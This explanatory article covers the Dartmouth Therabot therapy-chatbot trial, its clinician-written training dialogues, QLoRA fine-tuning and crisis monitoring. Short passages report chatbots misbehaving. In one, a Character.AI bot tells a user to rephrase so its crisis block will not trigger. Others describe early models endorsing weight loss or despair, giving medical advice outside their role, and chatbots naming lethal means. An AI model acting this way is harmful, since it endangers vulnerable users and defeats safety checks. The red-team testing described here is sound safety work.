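# The Therabot randomized trial and training therapy chatbots on clinician-written dialogues

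## What Therabot is and how the trial was set up

Therabot is a smartphone chatbot that holds text conversations modelled on psychotherapy. A group at Dartmouth College, led by the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, began work on it in 2019. In the spring of 2024 the group ran a randomized trial with 210 adults from across the United States who had marked symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. People with access to Therabot improved more on all three kinds of symptom than people without it.

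The trial drew attention partly because therapists are scarce. In *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), published in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, Jacobson estimated that about one person in five has an anxiety or depressive disorder in a given year, and said that most of them do not see a mental-health provider even once. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, counts 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the country. Companies are filling this gap with chatbots that have little evidence behind them. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* cites industry estimates of more than 100 chatbots for mental health. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Michigan Public (2025) that Therabot had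 several of the qualities her field had been hoping technologists would attend to, including a basis in psychological science and some evidence that it works and is safe.

Heinz and colleagues call theirs the first randomized trial to show that a fully generative therapy chatbot works for clinical-level symptoms. Trials of therapy chatbots go back to 2017, when college students used Woebot, a scripted chatbot, for two weeks. Their depression scores fell more than those of students who received only information, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Woebot's maker later planned a two-week randomized comparison of a generative and a non-generative version. Under the protocol, Woebot Health's *An Exploratory Randomized Controlled Trial of Participant Satisfaction with the BUILD Mobile*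 (2023), the trial was open to adults with or without clinical symptoms and would mainly measure their satisfaction. Therabot's "first" therefore applies to treating people with clinical-level symptoms, not to every randomized test of generative AI in mental health. In a later trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone.

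### The therapy and the software

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured psychotherapy that aims to relieve symptoms by working on what people think and do. A therapist might help a patient test a bleak belief against the evidence, or plan activities the patient has stopped doing because of depression. "Third-wave" forms of CBT add acceptance and mindfulness, so the patient also practises noticing a painful thought without arguing with it or acting on it. In *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, his review of the trial paper for The Mental Elf, Robert Meadows classes Therabot as third-wave CBT.

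Researchers who test a psychotherapy usually write it down in a treatment manual, a session-by-session description that lets different therapists deliver the same treatment. A trained therapist can use experience to fill in what the manual leaves out. Developers of therapy chatbots need another way to get the therapy into the software.

Older therapy chatbots are rule-based, following a decision tree to choose among replies that people wrote in advance. Washington University in St. Louis describes one of its own in *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care*. It is a closed system whose conversations experts wrote and then refined with feedback from users. The designers of such a system know every sentence it can send, but it responds poorly to anything they did not foresee. Jacobson blames this rigidity for the low engagement and high dropout of earlier digital treatments.

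A generative chatbot composes its replies word by word with a language model. Developers start from a base model, a general language model that has learned from large amounts of text and has no particular training in therapy. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples so that its internal weights, the numbers that determine its output, change. The Dartmouth group fine-tuned Therabot on invented conversations between a patient and a therapist, with the team writing both sides. "Clinician-written dialogues" is a convenient name for them but a loose one. Research assistants wrote the conversations, according to the trial's public registration as copied in Trials.co's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders* (2023), and the team that developed them included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot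 Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported. (Heinz has since told a local newspaper that the group trained its own model "from scratch", but the trial paper describes fine-tuning.)

Therabot's model trained on dialogues the team had written, then composed new sentences that no team member had seen before users read them. People also write the dialogue for a rule-based chatbot, but its users read the writers' own sentences. Heinz said of Therabot in Dartmouth's announcement that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back."

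Participants either opened a conversation or answered a notification. The app then sent the model a prompt, the conversation history and the newest message. Therabot might reply with sympathy, ask for more detail or suggest an exercise. If someone reported feeling nervous and overwhelmed, for example, it might suggest taking a step back to ask why. During the trial, staff read the replies after participants had received them.

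### What a waitlist comparison can establish

Depression and anxiety rise and fall without treatment. People are also more likely to answer an advertisement for a mental-health study when they feel bad, so many would feel somewhat better a month later even without the chatbot. In a before-and-after comparison, that improvement would look like an effect of the chatbot.

Random assignment removes this problem. Chance decides who gets the chatbot, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and any recovery that would have happened anyway happens in both. With a waitlist control, the comparison group gets nothing during the trial and receives the treatment afterwards. The difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the effect of having Therabot rather than waiting for it. It doesn't show how much of that effect comes from the therapeutic content and how much from attention, novelty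 or the disappointment of having to wait.

### The trial step by step

The group recruited participants through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms, according to a brief from its Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. The registration copied in Trials.co lists a broader original plan that included Facebook, Google Ads, Reddit, mailing lists and MTurk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks.

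Respondents filled in screening questionnaires online and had to score above the cutoff for depression, generalized anxiety or disordered eating to enter. According to the registration, the trial excluded people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis, and people already in treatment for active suicidality, so it provides little evidence about how Therabot would work for the patients who worry clinicians most. The team assumed participants were who they said they were unless the data looked irregular.

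The researchers sorted the 210 eligible people by condition into depression, generalized anxiety, and clinically high risk for feeding and eating disorders (CHR-FED). They then randomized people within each group, assigning a total of 106 to Therabot and 104 to the waitlist. Sorting first keeps one arm from ending up by chance with most of the anxious participants. The team had simulated many trials to estimate the statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Enrolment matched the registered target of 210.

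For the first four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group every day to start a conversation, and participants could also use it whenever they liked. For the next four weeks, the prompts stopped but participants kept their access. The eight-week results therefore don't show whether the benefit lasts after treatment ends, as follow-ups in trials of ordinary psychotherapy often do.

The waitlist group had no access to Therabot for the full eight weeks but could use it afterwards. Jacobson told The Dartmouth that participants in this group "were free to go out and try other forms of therapy". The researchers also planned to contact both groups equally where possible, so that calls and reminders from staff would not favour the Therabot group.

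Everyone answered questionnaires at the start, at four weeks and at eight weeks. The primary outcomes, the results a trial's main claim is based on, were the changes in symptoms at four and eight weeks. Secondary outcomes covered how much people used the app, how satisfied they were, and the working alliance, meaning the patient's sense of trust and shared goals with the therapist.

The registration lists the trial as single-blind, with the "outcomes assessor" unaware of who was in which arm. This gives little protection against bias, because all the primary outcomes come from questionnaires that participants filled in about themselves, and every participant knew whether they had the chatbot.

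A later copy of the registration, on the trial-listing site Syfrah (2023), dates the first enrolment to 11 March 2024 and the last visit for a primary outcome to 18 May. If those dates are exact, the last participant must have started by about 23 March, which leaves less than two weeks for recruiting 210 people. Advertising on social media can evidently fill a trial of this kind very fast, though the participants were all people willing at the time to try a chatbot for their mental health.

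### Who took part

The participants' mean age was 33.9, according to Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), a repost of a Medscape Medical News report. The Mental Elf reports that 125 of the 210 participants (59.5%) identified as female, 53.3% were non-Hispanic white, and 79% identified as heterosexual. About 42% had a bachelor's degree, and another 17% had a master's or higher. Meadows criticizes the paper for passing over education quickly, since education tends to go with income and the sample may have been better off than the people a cheap chatbot is supposed to reach. The researchers acknowledge that the trial may have attracted younger, technically minded people who were open to AI.

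Roughly 27% of participants were already receiving some kind of treatment, including 17 people who were receiving both medication and psychotherapy. For about a quarter of the sample, the trial therefore tested Therabot as an addition to other care. Only seven people, about 3%, withdrew or dropped out of contact over the eight weeks. This is a strength of the trial, because when many people abandon a digital treatment, those who remain are often the ones it suited, and their average results overstate its benefit.

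The three symptom groups overlapped. At the start, 142 people met the criterion for depression, 116 the one for generalized anxiety and 89 the one for CHR-FED. These add up to 347 across 210 people, so at least 69 people, about a third of the sample, met more than one criterion. Each symptom result comes from only part of the sample, with at most 142 people across both arms for depression and at most 89 for eating-disorder risk, or about 45 per arm if randomization split them evenly. The results are also not independent, because many of the same people count toward more than one, and someone whose depression lifts will often worry less as well.

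The trial had 210 participants, 106 in the Therabot arm and 104 controls. They had reported symptoms on questionnaires, as Psychiatric News correctly says. Dartmouth's March 2025 announcement makes two common errors about them. It says the trial "consisted of 106 people", which counts only the Therabot arm, and mentions the controls only further down. It also says participants had diagnoses. A diagnosis normally requires a clinician to interview the patient and rule out other explanations, and some people who score high on a screening questionnaire would not receive one.

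The second error, describing participants as diagnosed, has lasted longer. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives all the numbers correctly but still describes the participants with depression and anxiety this way. The error is larger for eating disorders, because the 2025 announcement at one point lists "an eating disorder" among the diagnoses. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review, points out that the CHR-FED group had a raised risk but no established eating disorder, so it treats the result as evidence about prevention.

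### What the questionnaires measure

On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as low mood, poor sleep or loss of interest. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and clinicians commonly read 10 or more as at least moderate depression. It is the easiest of the three measures to interpret because a fall of 5 points or more is an accepted standard for a change that matters to patients.

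The trial measured generalized anxiety with the GAD-Q-IV, which covers excessive and uncontrollable worry, its physical symptoms, and how far it disrupts a person's life. It is usually scored from 0 to 13, with higher scores for worse anxiety. For the eating-disorder group, the trial used the Weight Concerns Scale, which averages the answers to five questions about weight and dieting into a score from 0 to 100, according to the record of another chatbot trial (Syfrah, 2025). Higher scores mean more concern.

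The Mental Elf notes that neither of these two scales has an agreed threshold for a meaningful change. Readers have to rely on Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary among people. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as large, but a large d does not mean that a typical patient would notice the difference. Points on different scales are not comparable either, since a three-point fall is large on the GAD-Q-IV but trivial on the Weight Concerns Scale.

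### The registration and the change of eating-disorder measure

Researchers register a trial publicly before it starts so that they cannot wait for the data and then pick the measure that came out best. Dartmouth submitted the Therabot trial to the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov on 22 August 2023 (NCT06013137). The first version of the registration lists the same depression and anxiety measures as the published paper, but a different measure for eating disorders. The Trials.co copy from August 2023 lists the EDE-QS, a short form of a standard questionnaire on eating-disorder symptoms, while the paper reports the Weight Concerns Scale.

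The investigators later changed the registration. The later copy at Syfrah, last updated on 27 June 2025, names the SWED, the Stanford-Washington University eating-disorder screen, which contains the Weight Concerns Scale. The investigators therefore made the change during the 22 months between the earlier version and this one, a period that includes the whole trial and the publication of its results. Another copy, at Power, shows that they revised the record on 15 April 2024, when participants were about five weeks in, but it lists the outcome only as "Eating Disorders Symptoms", without naming a questionnaire. None of these copies gives a more exact date or a reason for the change.

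A switch after the team had seen the data would considerably weaken the eating-disorder result, but a switch before the first participant enrolled would be routine. The 2023 version already used the SWED to screen applicants, so the team had always planned to collect those answers and may have just dropped a redundant questionnaire. That is plausible, but it is a guess. Even the amended entry is less specific than the paper, since it lists the whole screen and the paper reports only one five-question part of it.

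The switch also changed what the trial measured. The long form of the EDE-QS covers concern with weight and shape as well as eating-disorder behaviours over the previous 28 days, according to a trial record at Syfrah. The Weight Concerns Scale covers concern with weight and dieting. An improvement on it means that people worried less about their weight, but not necessarily that they binged, purged or starved themselves any less. The switch does not affect the depression and anxiety results.

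### Where Therabot stands now

Valley News (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, Therabot was available only in approved research studies, and that Heinz could not say when or whether it would reach the market. A tool that analyses uploaded chat logs for relationship problems and a subscription wellness app are also called Therabot, but neither is connected with Dartmouth. Jacobson has warned that the trial's results are specific to the system his group built and so should not be applied to other chatbots.

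In July 2026, Dartmouth said that Therabot was in beta testing and that several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz, the two lead investigators, have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to eventually bring it into use, so they have a commercial interest in the results of later trials. Dartmouth College funded the 2025 study.

The route to general release looks less certain than it did when the results came out. In April 2025 Jacobson was planning a trial comparing Therabot with human therapists, as a step towards clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By August 2026 Heinz doubted that FDA approval would ever come, because the agency is used to judging products that stay fixed and a system like Therabot keeps changing. States have begun to set their own conditions. A Vermont law signed in June 2026 requires a licensed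 professional to check mental-health advice written by AI before it goes to a patient. The Dartmouth trial would not have met that standard, because staff read the replies only after they were sent.

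## How the training dialogues were written and used to train the model

The hardest part of building Therabot, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story, was finding text that could teach a model what a good therapist does. The group first trained a model on conversations from online peer-support forums, because research had linked such forums to better mental health among cancer survivors. When the researchers typed that they felt depressed and asked what to do, the model replied that it just wanted its life to be over. They then switched to transcripts of training videos for psychotherapists. The model trained on those answered "Mm hmm, go on", and by about the fifth exchange it usually traced the user's problems to a parent. In Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), a podcast interview, Jacobson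 said that about one in ten of the video-trained model's replies were personalized, clinically appropriate and responsive, compared with about nine in ten after the group trained a model on dialogues it had written itself.

Jacobson blamed the data for both failures, because the models had accurately copied its patterns. People on support forums often respond to someone's despair by describing their own. A therapist's "mm-hm" works in person, where the patient can also see the therapist nod, but in a chat window it gives the patient nothing to respond to. Psychologists train with the same videos, so the therapy in them was presumably sound, but it did not work as text. The group decided to write new conversations specifically for chat. "Our secret sauce is ultimately the data," Jacobson said in *Can Apps Help Solve the Mental Health Crisis?*, an article in the Dartmouth medical magazine Vitals.

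### From treatment manual to dialogue

The writers worked only from treatment manuals that researchers had tested in randomized trials. The team read each manual chapter by chapter. One chapter may cover psychoeducation, in which the therapist explains how a condition works, and another may cover behavioural activation, or planning activities. The team picked out the techniques that would work in a text chat, and Jacobson thinks most techniques in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) would.

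Next, a writer invented a patient with a personality and a problem, and wrote both sides of the conversation. In Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), Jacobson explained that the therapist's lines were what the team would most want to say if it were in the conversation live, acting as Therabot. When Pushkin's interviewer compared the work to writing a screenplay, Jacobson agreed, except that the content had to come from treatments already known to work. Another member of the team reviewed each dialogue and gave feedback before it entered the training set.

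A therapy manual may specify that a technique should be introduced in the third session, but it doesn't cover how to reply to someone who writes at two in the morning that they have just cancelled on a friend again. The person writing the dialogue has to decide on a reply, so the dialogues contain many decisions that no trial of the manual tested.

One such decision was how soon to offer help. A psychologist may interview a new patient for three hours, or even six, before starting treatment. The group learned early on that users would not accept a chatbot that asked question after question and gave nothing back, so Therabot starts with whatever problem the user brings. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years of experience who is not involved in the project, praised its basis in CBT in an interview with Valley News. But he thinks good therapy begins with working out who the patient is.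 A patient may have panic disorder, social anxiety, recurrent depression and an avoidant personality all at once, and he doubts that software can assess the whole person from typed words alone.

Jacobson's partial answer is that the training set includes many complex cases. His standard example of overlapping problems is a person who drinks at social events to quiet their anxiety. Older digital programs would offer this person separate modules on anxiety and alcohol, while a therapist would treat the two together. In Geisel School of Medicine's *Dartmouth researchers look to meld therapy apps with modern AI*, Jacobson attributed the long development to the number of different problems a real therapist has to be ready for. Dialogues about complex cases can teach a model to link problems that a user mentions, but they do not replace the hours of assessment Candido has in mind, because a user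 may never mention the problem that matters most.

General-purpose chatbots tend to agree with their users, but a therapist who only agrees leaves distorted beliefs unchanged. The team therefore steered Therabot towards Socratic questioning, which means asking questions that lead patients to test their beliefs for themselves. It also trained the chatbot to keep a professional role. When participants told Therabot they loved it, as several did, it had been trained to acknowledge the statement and ask what made them feel that way. The team also wanted Therabot to keep talking with users in crisis. In an interview with Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson said that much of the training data deals with crisis intervention because a person in danger may be willing to talk only to the chatbot.

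### An example

The following dialogue was invented to illustrate the method and does not come from Therabot's training data. Suppose the chapter covers social anxiety. Its main technique is exposure, in which patients deliberately enter situations they fear and stay long enough to learn that the distress passes. The therapist and patient first make an exposure hierarchy, which lists these situations from easiest to hardest, and then work through it in that order.

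The writer invents a 26-year-old man who started an office job three months ago, apologizes a lot and eats lunch alone in his car. In his first message, he says his team invited him to lunch today and he told them he had a call. The writer has the therapist say that the excuse was probably a relief and ask what he thought would happen if he went, whereas an untrained friend might assure him that his colleagues like him. The man replies that his hands would shake and everyone would notice.

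In the next turn the therapist explains, in two sentences, that skipping lunch calms him today but gives him no chance to find out whether he is right. The therapist then suggests he list a few situations at work and rate how frightening each one is from 0 to 100. He lists four: saying good morning to the woman at the next desk (20), asking a question in a small meeting (45), having lunch with one colleague (60) and having lunch with the whole team (85). The therapist proposes starting with the good morning, asks when he could try it tomorrow, and has him write down what he expects to happen so they can compare it with what actually happens.

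A colleague then reviews the dialogue. If the draft had started the patient with the team lunch, the reviewer would point out that, under the manual, exposure starts with easier situations. The reviewer might also cut a line promising that nobody will notice his hands, because the exposure is meant to let him find that out himself. The model learns from the three therapist turns in the finished dialogue, each with everything before it as context.

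Even here, a lot depends on the writer's taste. Another competent therapist might have spent two more turns on sympathy before mentioning a list, and followed the manual just as well. A training set full of such dialogues would produce a slower, gentler chatbot.

### Who the writers were

Jacobson told Pushkin that postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates in his group wrote the dialogues. Heinz and Jacobson led the work, and Dartmouth says other psychologists and psychiatrists were also consulted.

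Jacobson tends to say that "experts" wrote the dialogues and that another expert reviewed each one, and he calls the training method "expert supervised fine-tuning". The trial paper uses the term "expert-curated" for the dialogues, as quoted in The Mental Elf. In this project, "expert" and "clinician-written" mean that the content came from tested manuals, clinicians led the team and a second person checked every dialogue. They do not mean that a licensed therapist wrote each reply. Jacobson told Pushkin only that the reviewer was "another member of the team", so students may have checked each other's work. It is unclear how often a qualified clinician read a dialogue before the model was trained on it. An undergraduate working closely from a good manual may well write a sound behavioural-activation exchange, but crisis conversations are harder, so the reviewer's qualifications would matter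 more for those.

By Jacobson's account, about 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the project, or roughly 1,000 hours each. That is half a year of full-time work per person and about 50 working years in all. It is less clear how much of this time went into writing. According to the Star, the dialogues alone took more than 100 people three years. The Mental Elf's summary of the trial paper gives the 100,000 hours as the time spent developing the whole chatbot, which would include programming and testing. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the hours of writing and review.

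The number of dialogues is even less certain. When Pushkin's interviewer asked whether the team had written the equivalent of thousands of hours of sessions, Jacobson answered, "Hundreds of thousands." Taken literally, this would mean that the team wrote more than an hour of therapy for every hour it worked, in addition to reviewing and testing. He may have meant individual dialogues or exchanges. At half an hour each, 100,000 hours of work would be enough to write 200,000 short ones.

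Other teams have used much less training data. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of such systems and found that 12 used fine-tuning on curated data. For TeaBot, psychology students collected 240 examples of distorted thinking from the CBT literature, and a licensed psychologist validated them. VCounselor's developers used 80 annotated counselling cases, and DrBot's used 7,000 lines from therapy transcripts.

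The same review misdescribes Therabot's training data as "expert-curated transcripts from CBT sessions", which sounds like recordings of real patients. The dialogues simulated CBT sessions, as Psychiatric News correctly says, so no patient's words went into them. Heinz told Valley News that the group has not trained on the conversations from its studies either. Doing so would require every participant's consent, and deleting names would not be enough to stop a reader from identifying someone.

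Writers asked to produce training dialogues by hand can now use a chatbot to generate them instead. Another Dartmouth project, a student-support chatbot called Evergreen, pays students to write conversations of 100 or more messages so that it will sound like someone who knows undergraduate life. The Dartmouth (2026) reported concern about AI-generated dialogues in that project. A model trained on them would learn to imitate another chatbot rather than a student. There is no sign that this happened with Therabot, whose team had been writing dialogues for years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

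### Testing the model and filling the gaps

The team trained a model on the dialogues, talked to it and rated its replies, a process Jacobson calls fidelity assessment. The nine-in-ten figure comes from this assessment and dates from about six months before the launch of ChatGPT, or around mid-2022. He described the replies that passed as exactly what the team would want. He did not say in either podcast how many replies the team rated, or whether the raters knew which model had written them. He uses "we" throughout when describing the findings, which suggests that the team did not use outside raters.

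The team spent most of the next two years on safety, including a separate model to detect crises. Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, also reports that two of the five years of development were spent on safety. Team members tried to get Therabot to endorse things that would make a user's condition worse. In one test, they said they wanted to lose weight. Jacobson said almost any general-purpose model will help with that, even though the user may have an eating disorder and already be dangerously thin. Early versions of Therabot made the same mistake. The testers also discussed the ethics of suicide with the model to see whether it would agree that a suffering person should be able to end their life.

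Whenever the model gave a poor answer, the team wrote new dialogues showing a better one and trained the model again. The team repeated this until the testers no longer found weaknesses, about four and a half years into the project, and then judged Therabot ready for the randomized trial.

This method can deal very thoroughly with the dangers a team anticipates, but it does little about others. During the trial, a number of participants described symptoms of sexually transmitted diseases and asked how to treat them, which the team had not expected. Therabot gave them medical advice. Jacobson said most of it was reasonable, but the team would have wanted Therabot to send them to a doctor.

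### The base models

Jacobson named Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Llama 2, from Meta, as the base models for the trial. Both are openly available, so anyone can download the weights and train them further. Olisaeloka and colleagues give the versions as Falcon-7B and Llama 2-70B, which have about 7 billion and 70 billion weights. They also report that the group used QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning large models on modest hardware. The trial paper cites the publications behind Falcon, Llama 2 and QLoRA.

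The review calls the two models an ensemble. An ensemble usually combines the outputs of several models, but the review does not explain how Therabot used its two together. One model might have drafted replies and the other checked them, or each might have handled different conversations.

Both base models came out in 2023, a year after the evaluation that produced the nine-in-ten figure. That evaluation tested an earlier model, which Jacobson says would now count as tiny. In these interviews, he gave no comparable figure for the models that trial participants used. Those models were much larger and were trained on more dialogues, so they probably did better.

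Jacobson told Hepburn that the group trains each new base model on the same dialogues, and that Therabot's behaviour stays fairly similar as a result. In his experience, a new base model mostly adds intellectual capacity. The group can therefore switch to a better base model whenever one appears and keep the same training set.

Jacobson's account and the amount of text involved both conflict with a strict reading of "from scratch," the phrase Valley News attributed to Heinz. Read strictly, it would mean that training started from random weights, with no base model. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the Dartmouth team had spent all of its 100,000 hours typing 1,000 words an hour, it would have produced 100 million words, less than a ten-thousandth of that amount.

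The team made the data from scratch, not the model, and Jacobson uses the same words for the dataset. "From scratch" is the reporter's paraphrase, not a direct quotation. Heinz probably meant that Dartmouth runs its own fine-tuned model on servers it controls, since elsewhere in the article he contrasts Therabot with apps that rent access to a company's model. His term in the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *An unexpected antidote to a growing mental health crisis*, "purpose-built", is more accurate.

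### How fine-tuning changes the model

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. To fine-tune it on a dialogue, the software feeds it the conversation up to one of the therapist's turns and checks how probable it found the words that the human writer put there. The measure of error, called the loss, is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | conversation, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t in the written reply, y_<t is the tokens before it in that reply, and "conversation" is everything before that reply. The sum runs over the tokens in the therapist's turns. If the model gave the writer's token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss, compared with 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The software calculates how a small change in each trainable number would affect the loss, shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the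 loss, and goes on to the next example.

This is the standard method. Developers commonly leave the patient's turns out of the sum, as here, so that the model learns to answer patients rather than imitate them. The public descriptions of Therabot do not include this level of detail.

Training only makes the model more likely to write what the writers wrote. The formula doesn't measure whether a patient gets better, and it contains no rule such as "start exposure with the easiest step". But if the therapist in many dialogues starts with the easiest step on a patient's list, the trained model will tend to do the same with a new user whose list it has never seen. The earlier failures had the same cause. In the therapy videos, the therapist's next words were very likely to be "mm-hm", so a model trained on them learned to say that.

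The loss also weights all tokens equally. In the example about the office worker, whether the advice is sound depends on the words that choose the good morning over the team lunch, but each of those words counts no more than a comma. A model can therefore learn a good therapist's tone before it learns their judgement. Writers can counter this by writing many dialogues in which the same principle leads to different advice for different patients.

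Adjusting all 70 billion weights of the larger model would take a great deal of computer memory. The group's method avoids this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W, the adapted version is

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W stays frozen. B and A are two much thinner matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The rank r sets how thin they are, and the constant α scales the adapter's effect. B starts as all zeros, so when training begins, W' equals W and the model behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

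Some of the matrices in Llama 2-70B measure 8192 by 8192, so each holds about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 8192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, so the software trains about 0.4% as many as it would if it adjusted W itself. This is less flexible, because an adapter of rank 16 can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions, but in practice that is often enough to give a model a new style or task.

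The "Q" in QLoRA stands for quantized. The method stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, which allows 16 levels, and keeps a scaling factor for each small block of weights. This shrinks 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes, at the usual 16 bits each, to about 35, which fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The software converts the weights back to a more precise format whenever it calculates with them, and keeps the adapters in that format throughout. A university laboratory can afford to train a model this way and to repeat the training each time its writers add dialogues.

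Because W never changes, the model keeps everything the base model learned from the internet, and fine-tuning only makes some replies more probable and others less so. This helps when a user brings up something the dialogues never covered, such as a visa problem or a sick dog. It is also a risk, because the internet's material on therapists includes, as Jacobson has pointed out, fiction in which they have affairs with their clients. The advice on sexually transmitted diseases very likely came from the base model's general knowledge too, since the team had not thought to write dialogues on the subject.

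Important settings are unpublished, as far as the available accounts show. Olisaeloka and colleagues do not report the rank of Therabot's adapters, the value of α, which matrices received an adapter or how many times the model went through the data. The rank of 16 used above is a common choice, given only as an example. The dialogues and the fine-tuned weights do not appear to be public either. Another laboratory could copy the method but could not rebuild Therabot or check the quality of the dialogues for itself.

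### How Therabot produces a reply

The fine-tuned model takes the prompt, the conversation history and the new message as a single text and assigns each token in its vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama 2) a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Because of the randomness, the same message can produce different replies.

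Therabot's weights stay fixed while it talks with a user, so it does not learn from the user in the way it learned from the dialogues. Anything it appears to remember about someone has to be in the text that the app sends to the model.

Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the prompt instructed the model to use evidence-based strategies and take the conversation history into account, but their review does not include its full wording. Participants in the trial were thus talking to a base model combined with adapters and a written prompt, although Jacobson gives most of the credit to the data.

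A typical participant's full conversation history was probably too long for the models to take in at once. Llama 2 as Meta released it can take in 4,096 tokens, or around 3,000 words, and Falcon-7B can take in half that. Participants sent 260 messages on average. If Therabot sent as many replies, and messages averaged a modest 30 words, the full history would come to more than 15,000 words. Unless the group had extended the models' limits, the app must have dropped or condensed the older parts. If a user asked in week four about the list of feared situations they had drawn up in week one, Therabot might no longer have had it, depending on how the app handled older messages.

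## How staff and software watched the conversations

The Therabot app delivered each reply within moments of the model writing it, before anyone at Dartmouth had seen it. Software checked the conversation for signs of danger as it happened, and staff read it afterwards.

### What a risky message set off

Hepburn describes a sample Therabot conversation in which a user writes that they start to feel overwhelmed and "get thoughts of not wanting to be here". The message contains neither "suicide" nor "die", so a search for those words would miss it.

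Therabot uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to monitor conversations for risk. Jacobson told Hepburn that the group has several, and that they estimate both the kind of risk and its level. The kinds are suicide, self-harm, violence towards others, substance use, and eating-disorder behaviour that could put someone in immediate danger. The level depends on how clearly the person intends to act. The classifiers are meant to distinguish people at acute risk, who want to end their lives in the near future, from people who think about death but don't intend to act on those thoughts, which is common among psychiatric patients.

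The message in the sample conversation triggered what the team calls the emergency module. A red button flashes in the app, and the user can use it to call 911 or 988 (the national suicide and crisis line) or to text the Crisis Text Line. The system also pages the research team, and someone calls or texts the user to assess the danger and, if necessary, connect them with more intensive care.

Therabot keeps answering even if the user ignores the button and refuses the team's calls. The model writes its crisis support for each conversation and does not use a stock warning. Jacobson said the team did not want the emergency module to intrude unnaturally.

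The module sometimes raises an alarm when there is no crisis, for instance when a user is only talking about death. It makes sense to accept many false alarms, because each one means a phone call for the team, while someone could die if the module misses an emergency.

### Why the team did not end such conversations

Other developers have chosen differently. In June 2025 Hepburn typed the sentence from the sample conversation into several general chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude gave the 988 number and asked a follow-up question, while Gemini and Copilot gave the number without inviting the user to say more. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented companions, did not react to the sentence. It did stop conversations that contained certain words, but one of its chatbots advised Hepburn to avoid the block by rephrasing, which teaches users who follow the advice to hide the danger.

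Some purpose-built systems also stop or restrict the chat. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe one, Clare R, that sends users to crisis services and blocks further use of the app. Another switches from the language model to replies that people wrote in advance as soon as it detects a suicidal message.

Jacobson argues for continuing the chat because some people will talk only to the chatbot. He thinks that closing it on someone who won't call 988 or answer the team's calls would make a bad outcome more likely. The trial could not test this view because everyone who had Therabot had the same emergency module.

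The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* takes the opposite position on crisis intervention. It says that chatbots do not reliably recognize a crisis, are not qualified to handle one, and may hurt people by trying. Some have told users about lethal means of suicide or coached them to hide their symptoms. The page covers chatbots in general, few of which have training dialogues about crises or staff on call, but part of its criticism also applies to Therabot. When the conversation continues, a model writes the next message to a suicidal person, and nobody can predict its exact words. A scripted reply is colder, but its wording is known in advance.

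Jacobson's argument for keeping the chatbot talking is strong if many people in a crisis would refuse to talk to a person, at least where the chatbot's crisis replies are good. If few would refuse, little is lost by sending a scripted reply and handing the user over to a crisis line. His choice was also easier to defend in the trial than it would be in an app without staff, because a person was trying to reach the user while the chatbot kept them talking.

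### Staff read everything

Jacobson told Hepburn that staff monitored every message to or from Therabot, whether or not the classifiers had flagged it, because nobody had run a trial like this before. Participants had consented to this monitoring. For the first half of the trial, Jacobson read all the messages himself, alongside colleagues. He told Pushkin that he did not sleep much and usually got to the messages within about an hour.

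An hour is a quick review time for a research team, but a typical Therabot conversation would have ended well before then. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, people who used Therabot spent an average of 6.18 hours on it over 24 days, or about 15 minutes per day of use. Staff can correct a bad reply after it is sent, but they can seldom prevent the participant from reading it and acting on it. When staff found an inappropriate reply, they contacted the participant to correct it. Participants could also report errors.

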